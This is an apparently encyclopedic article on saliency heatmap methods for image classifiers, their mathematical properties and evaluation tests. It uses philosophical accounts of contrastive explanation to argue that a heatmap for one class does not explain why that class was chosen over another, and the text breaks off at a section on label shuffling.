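# The limits of saliency heatmaps as explanations of a classifier's choice between outputs

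## What a saliency heatmap is and how it is computed

A saliency heatmap is a picture that colors each part of an input by its importance for one output of a machine-learning model. The input is usually a photograph, and the model is usually an image classifier, a neural network that sorts pictures into classes such as "dog" or "cat". Each color represents a number, called the attribution, which is meant to measure how much a pixel or region contributes to a chosen output score. Saliency heatmaps are sometimes called "sensitivity maps" or "pixel attribution maps".

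Heatmaps remain in wide use. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe attribution as one of the main ways people get some insight into how a complex model works. They list its purposes as debugging, user trust, regulatory compliance and scientific discovery, and the methods they survey also work on text models and on decision-tree ensembles fitted to tabular data. Medical imaging is an old application. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made heatmaps for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, where a specialist might want to know which lesions led to a grade.

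### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier takes in a grid of numbers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a typical network of the period. Its input is a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, or about 150,000 numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over this grid and records how strongly each patch matches each filter, producing one feature map per filter. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) then sets negative values to zero, and a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighborhood. After several rounds, the last layers combine the results into one number per class. The network learns its filters and other weights by training on 1.3 million labeled images in 1,000 classes.

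The number that a class receives at the end is its logit, a raw score that can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. With $S_c(x)$ for the logit of class $c$ on image $x$:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives an image the logits 3 for dog, 2 for wolf and 1 for cat. Softmax exponentiates these to get 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72, then divides each by their sum, 30.19, to get probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Each probability also depends on every logit. If the wolf logit rises from 2 to 3, the probability of dog drops to 0.468, even though the dog logit is unchanged.

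Each heatmap is computed for one chosen score. A network with 1,000 classes has 1,000 logits for any photograph, so any one method can produce 1,000 heatmaps; people usually look at the one for the winning class. They must also choose between the logit and the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the logit. They had been generating images that maximize a class's score, and they noticed that lowering the other classes' scores is enough to raise a class's probability. Researchers have never settled on one choice, though. Zeiler and Fergus tracked the probability of the correct class, and Sundararajan and colleagues defined their method for outputs between 0 and 1. One heatmap labeled "dog" may therefore be for the logit and another for the probability.

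In what follows, $f(x)$ is the chosen score, $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of that pixel.

### Methods based on the gradient

The **gradient** is the simplest attribution:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient at pixel $i$ is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel gets very slightly brighter and all the others stay the same. Simonyan and colleagues computed it with backpropagation, which training already uses to calculate how each weight affects the output, and extended the calculation to the pixels. One backward pass gives the whole map. The pixels with the largest gradients are those where a small change affects the score most.

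**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the pixel's own value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the derivative by the pixel's value turns a measure of sensitivity into something closer to a measure of contribution. If the score is a weighted sum of pixels, the product is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. However, a pixel with value zero gets zero, whatever its derivative. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier identifies the ball correctly.

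Both methods fail when the score has leveled off. In a one-variable example from Sundararajan and colleagues, the score $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both methods give the model's only feature no credit for the score.

**Integrated gradients** is their remedy. It needs a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of features, for which they used a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance that each pixel has traveled:

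$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the one-variable example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is one half. Multiplying that average by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the score. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over steps along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5 percent of the integral.

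**SmoothGrad** deals with a different trouble, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues added noise too faint for a person to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel still swung sharply, while the network went on classifying the image correctly. They concluded that a local average would mean more than the value at one point, and they averaged the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the image:

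$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon_m)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \varepsilon_m \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" found by visual inspection that noise of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values worked best, and that averaging the maps from more than 50 noisy copies of the image made little further difference. Other kinds of saliency map can be averaged in the same way.

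These methods give different results even for a linear model. For example, a score $f(x) = w \cdot x$ might have weights 2, −1 and 3 on three pixels A, B and C. An image with pixel values 2, 1 and 0 then has a score of 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. The derivative of $f$ with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, so the gradient is $w$ for every image. For integrated gradients, the derivative is constant along the path, so the integral is $w_i$ and the attribution for pixel $i$ is $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$.

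| Method | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| Gradient times input | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0, 0) | 4 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |

Depending on the row, pixel C is the most important pixel, irrelevant, or strong evidence against the class. Every row is correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures the effect of brightening C from its current value. The black baseline compares C with black, and C is already black. The gray baseline compares C with a brighter pixel, which would have raised the score by 3 points.

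### Methods that remove parts of the image

**Occlusion** needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a gray square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. If $x_{\setminus p}$ is the image with patch $p$ covered, the attribution of the patch is the fall in score:

$$\phi_p = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus p})$$

One photograph shows a Pomeranian with a ball. Covering the dog's face with a square made the probability of "Pomeranian" drop sharply, and the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". The method is slow because the network must be run separately for each position of the square. The square's size and color are also arbitrary.

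**LIME**, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers many regions at once. A standard algorithm first cuts the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar pixels. LIME then makes a large number of altered copies in which a random selection of superpixels is gray, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results. A copy $z$ is a list of ones (superpixel present) and zeros (superpixel gray), $x_z$ is the corresponding image, and $\pi(z)$ is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original:

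$$\min_{\phi} \; \sum_z \pi(z) \Big( f(x_z) - \phi_0 - \sum_i \phi_i z_i \Big)^2$$

The fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ are the attributions. To keep the result readable, Ribeiro and colleagues limited the number of superpixels in the fit (ten in their image example). Their $f$ is the probability of one class, and they explain each class separately.

**SHAP** borrows from game theory the Shapley value, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Imagine that the features of the image come into view one at a time in random order. The attribution of a feature is the average change in the expected score at the moment when that feature appears, over all possible orders. Writing $v(S)$ for the expected score when only the features in the set $S$ are known, and $d$ for the number of features:

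$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that a LIME-style fit recovers these values with a particular choice of weights $\pi(z)$, different from LIME's own. For a linear score with independent features, SHAP gives $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its average, so the average image serves as the baseline. On other scores, SHAP can differ from integrated gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the score $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits the whole score of 1 to $x_1$, the smaller input, while the Shapley calculation gives one half to each. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. The number of evaluations needed for exact computation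 doubles with each added feature, so SHAP on images relies on sampling or on superpixels.

### Methods that work through the network's layers

**Grad-CAM**, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there still have a spatial layout but respond to larger things than edges, such as parts of objects. For each feature map $A^k$, the method averages the gradient of the class logit over all $Z$ positions, which gives a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

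$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad L_{uv} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{uv} \Big)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues justify the last step by saying that they are interested in evidence for the class, and they suppose that locations with negative values mostly belong to other classes. In the networks they used, the result is a coarse 14 by 14 grid, which a program then enlarges to the size of the photograph.

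**Guided backpropagation** comes from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It runs like the ordinary gradient except at the ReLUs. Ordinary backpropagation lets a signal through a ReLU only if the unit was active, meaning that its input $a_i$ was positive. Guided backpropagation also demands that the signal $R_i$ coming down from above be positive:

$$R_i^{\text{below}} = R_i \cdot \mathbf{1}[a_i > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_i > 0]$$

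If three units have inputs 1, 2 and −1 and the arriving signals are 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1, the ordinary rule passes on 0.4, −0.5 and 0, and the guided rule passes on 0.4, 0 and 0. According to *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), a pixel stands out only if it is connected to the output by a path on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The maps are crisp and look convincing, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that replacing the network's learned weights with random ones left the maps almost unchanged.

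**Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP)**, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced, treats the score as a quantity to hand out. The output unit starts with relevance equal to its score. Each unit $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its input, $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, where $a_i$ is now the value that unit $i$ sends upward and $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two:

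$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j} + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}\big)} \, R_j$$

If a unit has relevance 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, it passes 6 and 2 down to them. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the fraction from becoming very large when contributions nearly cancel. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. As with the other methods, LRP must be run separately for each class. *What is relevant in a text document?*, which applies LRP to words, describes a separate redistribution for every target class.

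### Completeness and linearity

Two mathematical properties matter for reading these numbers. An attribution method is complete if the attributions sum to the change in score from the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

An attribution method is linear if the map for a weighted sum of scores is the same weighted sum of their individual maps. With a linear method, subtracting the map for the wolf logit from the map for the dog logit gives the map for the margin between them, which is the dog logit minus the wolf logit.

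| Method | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | No | Yes |
| Gradient times input | Only in special cases, such as $f(x) = w \cdot x$ | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | No | Yes, with signed gradients |
| Occlusion | No | Yes |
| LIME | No | Only if the same superpixels stay in the fit |
| SHAP, exact values | Yes, relative to the average score | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | No | Only before the final ReLU |
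| Guided backpropagation | No | No |
| LRP | Yes, apart from what $\epsilon$ and constant terms absorb | With $\epsilon = 0$ at the output layer; not in general |

Sarpong and Commey mark Grad-CAM as linear without qualification, which seems too strong, because Grad-CAM replaces negative totals with 0. Suppose a cell has a total of 2 for dog and −3 for wolf. The two finished maps show 2 and 0 there, which add up to 2, but the map for the sum of the two scores has a total of −1 and shows 0.

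Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so more than one method can satisfy it. Integrated gradients and SHAP both do, yet they give different attributions for $\min(x_1, x_2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues had argued that integrated gradients is the only method with a set of desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work produced counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They prove corrected versions, each of which identifies integrated gradients as the only method in a specified class that meets certain conditions. In one version, the conditions are completeness, linearity and two others.

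### From numbers to colors

The methods produce a list of signed numbers, often three per pixel, one for each color channel. Turning that list into a picture takes several more steps, each of which discards information. For example, Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value across the three channels, so their maps cannot show when the numbers for a pixel's red and blue channels have opposite signs.

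Taking absolute values discards the sign. For the three-pixel model with a black baseline, the attributions 4, −1 and 0 become 4, 1 and 0, so evidence against the class looks like weak evidence for it. Discarding the sign can be reasonable for gradients. Smilkov and colleagues note that a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, so in ordinary photographs the sign may reflect lighting more than evidence. They found the sign informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. A heatmap can keep the sign by using two colors. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* does this for tissue slides, with red for regions that favor the class and blue for regions that contradict it.

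Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so values of 4, −1 and 0 for pixels A, B and C become 4, 0 and 0. B and C then look the same, although B lowered the score and C had no effect on it.

Rescaling divides the map by its largest value so that the colors fill the available range, which discards the absolute size of the attributions. A map with the values 0.04, −0.01 and 0 produces the same picture as one with 4, −1 and 0, so a class with hardly any support can get a heatmap as vivid as the winning class's. Adebayo and colleagues note that rescaling also hides completeness, since the viewer can no longer add up the colors to get the score. Many programs also cap the highest values, often at the 99th percentile. This keeps a few extreme pixels from leaving the rest of the picture almost black, but the viewer can no longer tell how extreme they were.

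Smoothing a heatmap loses information about exact position. When a program stretches a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid over a 224 by 224 image, each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, and the gradual changes between cells come from the interpolation, not the network. Multiplying the attributions by the image instead adds detail. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the photograph can then appear in the heatmap even if the attributions have no edge there.

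### The deletion test

Different methods can produce quite different heatmaps for the same decision. In the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network labels a photograph of a dog beside a book "greyhound" with probability 0.35. The gradient and SmoothGrad maps highlight the dog and some areas around the book, while the Grad-CAM map highlights only the book. Nobody has a correct heatmap to compare these with, so researchers often test a map against the classifier itself.

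The deletion test ranks the pixels by attribution, removes them in batches starting with the highest-ranked (by blurring them or painting them black or gray), and runs the classifier again after each batch. If the map ranked the pixels well, the score should fall quickly. The area under the curve of score against share of pixels removed measures this, and lower is better. Removing pixels in random order provides a baseline. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the score should rise quickly if the map ranked them well.

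The outcome of a deletion test depends on what "remove" means. In the three-pixel model, integrated gradients with a black baseline ranks A first, and painting A black lowers the score from 3 to −1. The gradient ranks C first, but C is already black, so painting it black changes nothing. The gradient map therefore looks worse when removal means painting a pixel black. If removal instead means setting a pixel to 1, removing C raises the score from 3 to 6, by far the largest change that setting any one pixel to 1 can make. A deletion test therefore favors methods that define a missing pixel the same way the test does.

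Sundararajan and colleagues objected that a real network's score may also drop simply because a photograph with blacked-out pixels resembles nothing in the training data. They could find no empirical test that distinguished the effects of a bad attribution method from those of a badly behaved model or of the deletions themselves. One response, which Sarpong and Commey describe as ROAR (remove and retrain), is to train a new network on images that lack the highlighted pixels and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids the problem of unfamiliar images, but each measurement requires a full training run, and the retrained network is no longer the one whose decision the heatmap was meant to explain.

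The choice of score also affects this test. If the test measures the probability of dog, a deletion can lower that probability by raising the wolf logit, even if the dog logit doesn't change.

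## Three questions about a decision: where, what, and why this rather than that

A heatmap can do well on a deletion test without showing why the classifier chose one label over another. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates this with a photograph of a dog and two heatmaps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same, so they give no more reason to call the picture a husky than to call it a flute.

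Rudin concludes from the pair only that saliency maps can be incomplete explanations. She grants, for the sake of argument, that the classifier is right and that the explanation approximates it correctly, but argues that the explanation can still leave out so much that it makes no sense. A saliency map can help to determine which part of the image the classifier omits, but it doesn't show how the classifier uses the rest. In her caption, she writes more bluntly that saliency explains nothing "except where the network is looking". This pair of pictures cannot settle the separate question of whether heatmaps are faithful, meaning that they correctly reflect what the model computes.

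Rudin also objects to the habit of showing a heatmap only for the correct class. If the maps for all the classes were identical, the map for the correct class would still look sensible, even if the model were always wrong. She expects near-identical maps to be common because saliency maps tend to highlight edges. Finding out how common they are requires measuring the overlap between class maps on many images, not just one photograph. She recommends building models simple enough to need no separate explanation.

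The husky photograph raises three questions that are easy to run together:

- **Where** in the image is the evidence?
- **What** property of that place does the classifier respond to?
- **Why** did the classifier output "husky" rather than "flute", or rather than some other breed of dog?

Heatmaps address the first question, which is where in the image the classifier's decision came from. They may not answer the second, which is what property of those pixels mattered, because the same pixels can have many properties. For example, the pixels showing a dog's coat have both a color and a texture. If one classifier depended on the color and another on the texture, their heatmaps could still match. Changing the coat's color would reveal the difference, since only the first classifier would change its answer. The third question, of a kind that philosophers studied long before heatmaps existed,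 also involves a label that the classifier did not give, which is not in the photograph.

### Fact and foil

Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and a blind corner, each of which has its own causes. Nobody could list them all, so every answer to "why did it crash?" is partial, and people need ways to indicate which part they want. One way is to ask why the event happened rather than some alternative. The event is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil.

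Lewis's example is his visit to Melbourne in 1979. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University, in Melbourne, invited him. He also likes places with good friends, cool weather and plenty of trains, and that liking was among the causes of the trip. But it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, because it would equally have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford.

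People often leave the foil unstated. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, van Fraassen (1980) gives the example "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the second question. Van Fraassen argues that every why-question has a contrast class, a set of alternatives supplied by context, and that a good answer must favor the fact over the other members. He warns that high probability is not enough. A person who takes vitamin C will almost certainly recover from a cold, but if the vitamin has no effect on colds, it doesn't explain the recovery.

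Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives a counterexample to Lewis's account. Suppose Oxford had invited Lewis too. The Monash invitation would still be a cause of his going to Monash, and it would not have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so it passes Lewis's test. But it doesn't explain why he chose Monash over Oxford. Lipton's alternative, the difference condition, is that an answer must cite a cause of the fact where the foil has no corresponding cause, so the Monash invitation explains the choice only if Oxford did not invite him.

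Lipton modeled this on John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which an experimenter compares a case where an effect occurs with a similar case where it doesn't. Smith's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis, a late complication of the disease, and Jones does not, provided that Jones never had syphilis. If both men had it, Smith's syphilis is still a cause of his paresis but no longer explains why he rather than Jones got paresis. In van Fraassen's version, everyone at a man's country club has had untreated syphilis. The syphilis is a good answer when his mother asks why he got paresis and his brothers did not, but there is no answer to the question of why he got it and the other club members did not.

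A classifier can easily present the same problem as Lewis's two invitations. Pointed ears may raise the logits for "husky" and "wolf" by the same large amount. The ears are then a cause of the high husky score, so a faithful map for "husky" should highlight them, but they don't explain why the classifier chose "husky" rather than "wolf".

Lipton doesn't define when two causes correspond, or say what to do when there are many differences and some work against each other, as is normal in a photograph with thousands of pixels. *Contrastive explanation and the many absences problem* (Lavelle and Botterill, 2013) amends his condition to address the related question of why only a few of the countless things that did not happen belong in an explanation. Lipton also concedes that the condition works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as Smith and Jones. When the mercury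 in a thermometer rises rather than falls, there is only one case. A classifier that has labeled one photograph also provides only one case, since there is no second run in which it gave the other label.

Some contrasts also have no explanation. Lewis argues that when a chance process could have gone either way, the same causal history would have preceded both outcomes, so that history cannot explain why one occurred rather than the other. This problem does not arise for an image classifier that always outputs the class with the highest logit, but it does for a language model that draws its next word at random from the softmax probabilities. One can explain why a word was likely, but not why the draw produced that word rather than another.

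### Crows, magpies, bees and flies

*Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021) applies Lipton's condition to AI systems. In its first example, an algorithm correctly labels a picture of a crow. Highlighting the beak, feathers, wings, feet and color would be a good way to explain that label. But a person who asks why the label is "crow" instead of "magpie" already knows that the picture shows a bird. Most of that explanation wouldn't help them, because magpies have beaks and feet too. A good answer would point to a difference, such as the magpie's white coloring.

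To make this exact, Miller uses a structural causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. The rules make it possible to set a variable to a new value and work out what would follow, which supplies the second case that the thermometer lacked. A contrastive cause is a pair: some variables $X$ with their actual values $x$, and the same variables with other values $y$. Leaving aside some technicalities, the pair must meet five conditions:

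1. $X = x$ is at least part of a cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not occur.
3. In some hypothetical situation that the model allows, $X = y$ is at least part of a cause of the foil.
4. The two halves of the pair have no value in common.
5. No larger set of variables meets the first four conditions.

The fourth is Lipton's difference condition. Miller tries out the definition on an imaginary classifier that sorts arthropods by five features and outputs "unknown" for any combination not in its table:

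| Class | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Suppose the output is "bee". Changing any one of the five features would change the output, so all five are causes of it. The output is "bee" rather than "fly" because the animal has a stinger and has four wings instead of two. Its six legs don't explain this difference, since a fly also has six.

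Using the same table, the answer to why the output was "bee" changes with the foil, even though the bee and the classifier stay the same. For "bee" rather than "beetle", the answer includes the number of eyes as well as the stinger and the wings. For "bee" rather than "spider", it includes all five features, including the legs. If the output had been "fly", the only difference from "beetle" would be five eyes instead of two.

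Miller notes that a contrastive question can be easier to answer than a plain one. Someone who knows only the number of wings can't give the full cause of the output "bee", but can still say that the output was "bee" rather than "fly" because the insect had four wings instead of two. This answer gives both the value in the image (four) and the value that the foil, "fly", would have needed (two). An ordinary heatmap has only one number per location, so it can't show the second value.

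The example is simple because someone chose the variables in advance. An image classifier receives pixels, and "number of wings" may not correspond to anything it computes. Miller's definition describes what a contrastive answer would look like once the relevant variables are known, but researchers must still find those variables in a trained network.

### From "where" to "not why"

We can use these accounts to spell out the argument that Rudin's example suggests. Let A be the class that the classifier output and B the foil.

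1. A heatmap for A gives each location a number for its effect on A's score.
2. To explain why the output was A rather than B, one must cite something that favored A over B.
3. What favored A over B can change with the choice of B, even if the image, the classifier and A stay the same.
4. The heatmap for A stays the same whichever B the questioner has in mind.
5. So the heatmap for A is not, in general, an explanation of why the output was A rather than B.

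The description of the heatmap follows from how the heatmap is computed, and it holds even when the score is a probability. Softmax makes that probability depend on the logits of all the other classes, but no step of the calculation picks out one of them as the foil. The example of the bee, the fly and the spider shows that the right answer depends on B. The remaining premise, the second, is Lipton's, and a person could dispute it by saying that they never asked a contrastive question.

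For Lewis, a plain "why?" is a request for any information about the causal history, and location is information of that kind. He even defends the doctor who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". The explanation is feeble, but it rules out, for instance, that the opium is inert and the merchants secretly give each patient a real sleeping drug. A faithful heatmap that highlights the dog likewise rules out that the classifier relied on text in the corner of the photograph. Rudin's caption therefore seems slightly too strong. By Lewis's standard, "where" is already a small piece of explanation, though not the piece that someone puzzled about huskies and flutes needs.

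The conclusion holds only in general, because the highlighted region may happen to be the one that made the difference. A reader can't tell whether it did from the map for A alone, since that depends on how the same region affected B.

Even if a heatmap correctly locates the difference between two outputs, it doesn't show which property of that region mattered. Suppose a map shows that a classifier used the wings to choose between "bee" and "fly". The classifier could have relied on their number, shape or transparency, and the map would highlight the same pixels in each case.

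### Doesn't the heatmap already name a class?

One might object that the calculation starts from the score of a named class, so the map for "husky" should explain why the output was "husky", and since the classifier gives only one label, that output rules out "flute".

Lipton calls this pattern of reasoning the exclusion model. We first explain the fact by itself, then observe that it prevented the foil. He objects that the model gives the same explanation for every incompatible foil. Suppose that Johnson wins a race held at high altitude, and that he and Williams run especially well in thin air but Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson beat Christie, but it doesn't explain why he beat Williams. The exclusion model can't distinguish these cases. A heatmap for "husky" alone has the same problem, because it is the same whichever foil we choose.

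A heatmap computed for a named class also may not depend much on which class is named. In Rudin's example, the husky map and the flute map look nearly the same.

The objector might instead ask, "why husky rather than anything else?" Lipton thinks such questions are usually too indefinite to answer well, because there are so many ways for a thing not to happen. Johnson could have lost to any of several runners, for many different reasons. A classifier with 1,000 classes could have output any of 999 other labels instead of "husky".

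The objection is partly right. Many heatmaps do make a comparison, but between two inputs rather than two outputs. Integrated gradients with a black baseline, for example, compares the photograph's husky score with that of a black image. Miller calls questions that compare two situations bi-factual, and his example is a clinician who wants to see past patients with similar symptoms but a different diagnosis. "Why is the husky score high for this photograph but low for a black image?" is a good question of this type, but it doesn't involve the flute score.

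### When location is enough

Another objection is practical. People often want to know only where the evidence is, and then a heatmap may be all they need.

Knowing where the evidence lies in an image sometimes explains why a classifier chose one label over another. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the two candidate labels belong to different objects in different places, so learning that the score for "Pomeranian" depended on the dog's face largely explains why the answer was not "tennis ball". Location is also enough for someone checking whether a classifier relied on a part of the image that should be irrelevant, such as a border or a printed label, because the check compares one place with another, like the border with the animal.

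An expert can sometimes supply the property that a heatmap leaves out. When a heatmap highlights a lesion on the retina, a specialist knows what lesions look like and what they mean. But the network may have responded to something else at the same spot. The specialist's knowledge also helps less in explaining why the network chose one grade of a disease over a neighboring one. If the two grades involve the same kind of lesion in different numbers, the heatmaps for both could highlight the same places.

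Knowing which part of an image mattered tends not to be enough when a user wants to repair something. Lipton imagines that his car is emitting black smoke and that God gives him a complete account of the causes. This may not help him much, because many causes of the smoke are also causes of the car's normal running, and removing one of them might stop the engine. He needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, when a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf, a map that highlights the dog's head may not show the developer what to fix, because the network may need the head to recognize either animal.

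### Sorting heatmaps by the question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies saliency maps along two axes, according to the question a user wants answered. The first axis is the reference frame. A pointwise map answers "why husky?", while a contrastive map answers "why husky and not shih-tzu?" The second is granularity, which runs from a single class such as "husky" to a group such as "dog". Fur might help distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat, so a reader who doesn't know which question a map answers can easily misread it.

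Standard deletion tests track the score of only one class, so they are a poor check on a contrastive map. Elisha and colleagues therefore devised four new scores, one for each of four kinds of question. All four use deletion tests that black out 10 to 90 percent of the image and track the classifier's probabilities. For two classes, the test removes the regions that a map marks as favoring one class and measures how far the other class then leads. The other three scores average probabilities over groups of classes, which they took from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. A higher score is better in every test.

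They ran these tests on four image classifiers and three collections of photographs. The foil was a hard one, the second-highest class from the same group as the top class. These are the results for four of the methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, with photographs from the ImageNet collection:

| Question | IIA | Grad-CAM | SHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why sports car and not convertible? | 25.1 | 22.6 | 15.9 | 13.5 |
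| Why sports car and not other cars? | 5.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| Why car? | 46.2 | 42.6 | 33.2 | 27.6 |
| Why car and not truck? | 36.4 | 32.5 | 26.9 | 23.5 |

Iterated integrated attributions (IIA) extends integrated gradients by also integrating over layers inside the network. It came first on all four scores for every classifier. Integrated gradients came last on both convolutional networks, which Elisha and colleagues attribute to scattered maps that highlight many regions irrelevant to the distinction. Three of the four people who wrote the evaluation had also helped invent IIA. On an older contrastive score, CDROP, IIA came third among the methods for convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues treat this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because IIA's maps look focused, but in doing so they assume some of what the comparison was meant to test.

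The scores for "why car?" and "why car and not truck?" are the highest, so Elisha and colleagues also conclude that groups are easier to explain than individual classes. This is plausible, because a sports car and a convertible share most of their parts, but the scores are weak evidence for it, since each row uses a different formula. The two-class formula, for instance, doesn't subtract the gap between the classes before any pixels were removed, so part of that score may reflect the initial gap. Comparisons within a row are safer, and Elisha and colleagues found similar trends when they used blur or noise instead of black pixels.

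For the contrastive questions, the experiments used contrastive versions of the methods, such as a contrastive form of Grad-CAM, so the table compares contrastive maps with one another. It doesn't measure how badly an ordinary map for "sports car" would explain why the answer wasn't "convertible".

Both axes of the taxonomy concern classes, so every map it covers is still a set of locations. Elisha and colleagues describe maps that highlight "fur texture", but such a map highlights only the pixels where the fur is. "Texture" is the viewer's interpretation, and the map would highlight the same pixels if the classifier depended on the fur's color.

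## Testing whether heatmaps depend on the learned weights

A classifier's weights hold what it learned in training. If a heatmap stays the same when someone replaces those weights with random numbers, it can't explain what the weights do, whatever the class or foil. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this reasoning in 2018.

Every explanation method has some invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. A method is unsuitable for any task that depends on something it is invariant to. Debugging a network depends on its weights, for example, so a method whose output doesn't depend on them is no use for debugging. The gradient of a linear model doesn't have this problem, because it consists of the weights and any change to them changes the map.

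### Destroying the weights

The weight randomization test compares heatmaps of the same image from a trained network and from damaged copies of it. In the main version, the damage spreads from the output toward the input:

1. Compute the heatmap for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer, which outputs the logits, with random numbers, and compute the heatmap again.
3. Randomize the next layer down as well, and continue until no learned weights remain.
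4. Measure how similar each new heatmap is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues call this cascading randomization. They also randomized one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to find out which layers a map depends on.

For photographs, they used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which they randomized in 17 steps. They also trained a small convolutional network and a fully connected network, each on both MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

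### Shuffling the labels

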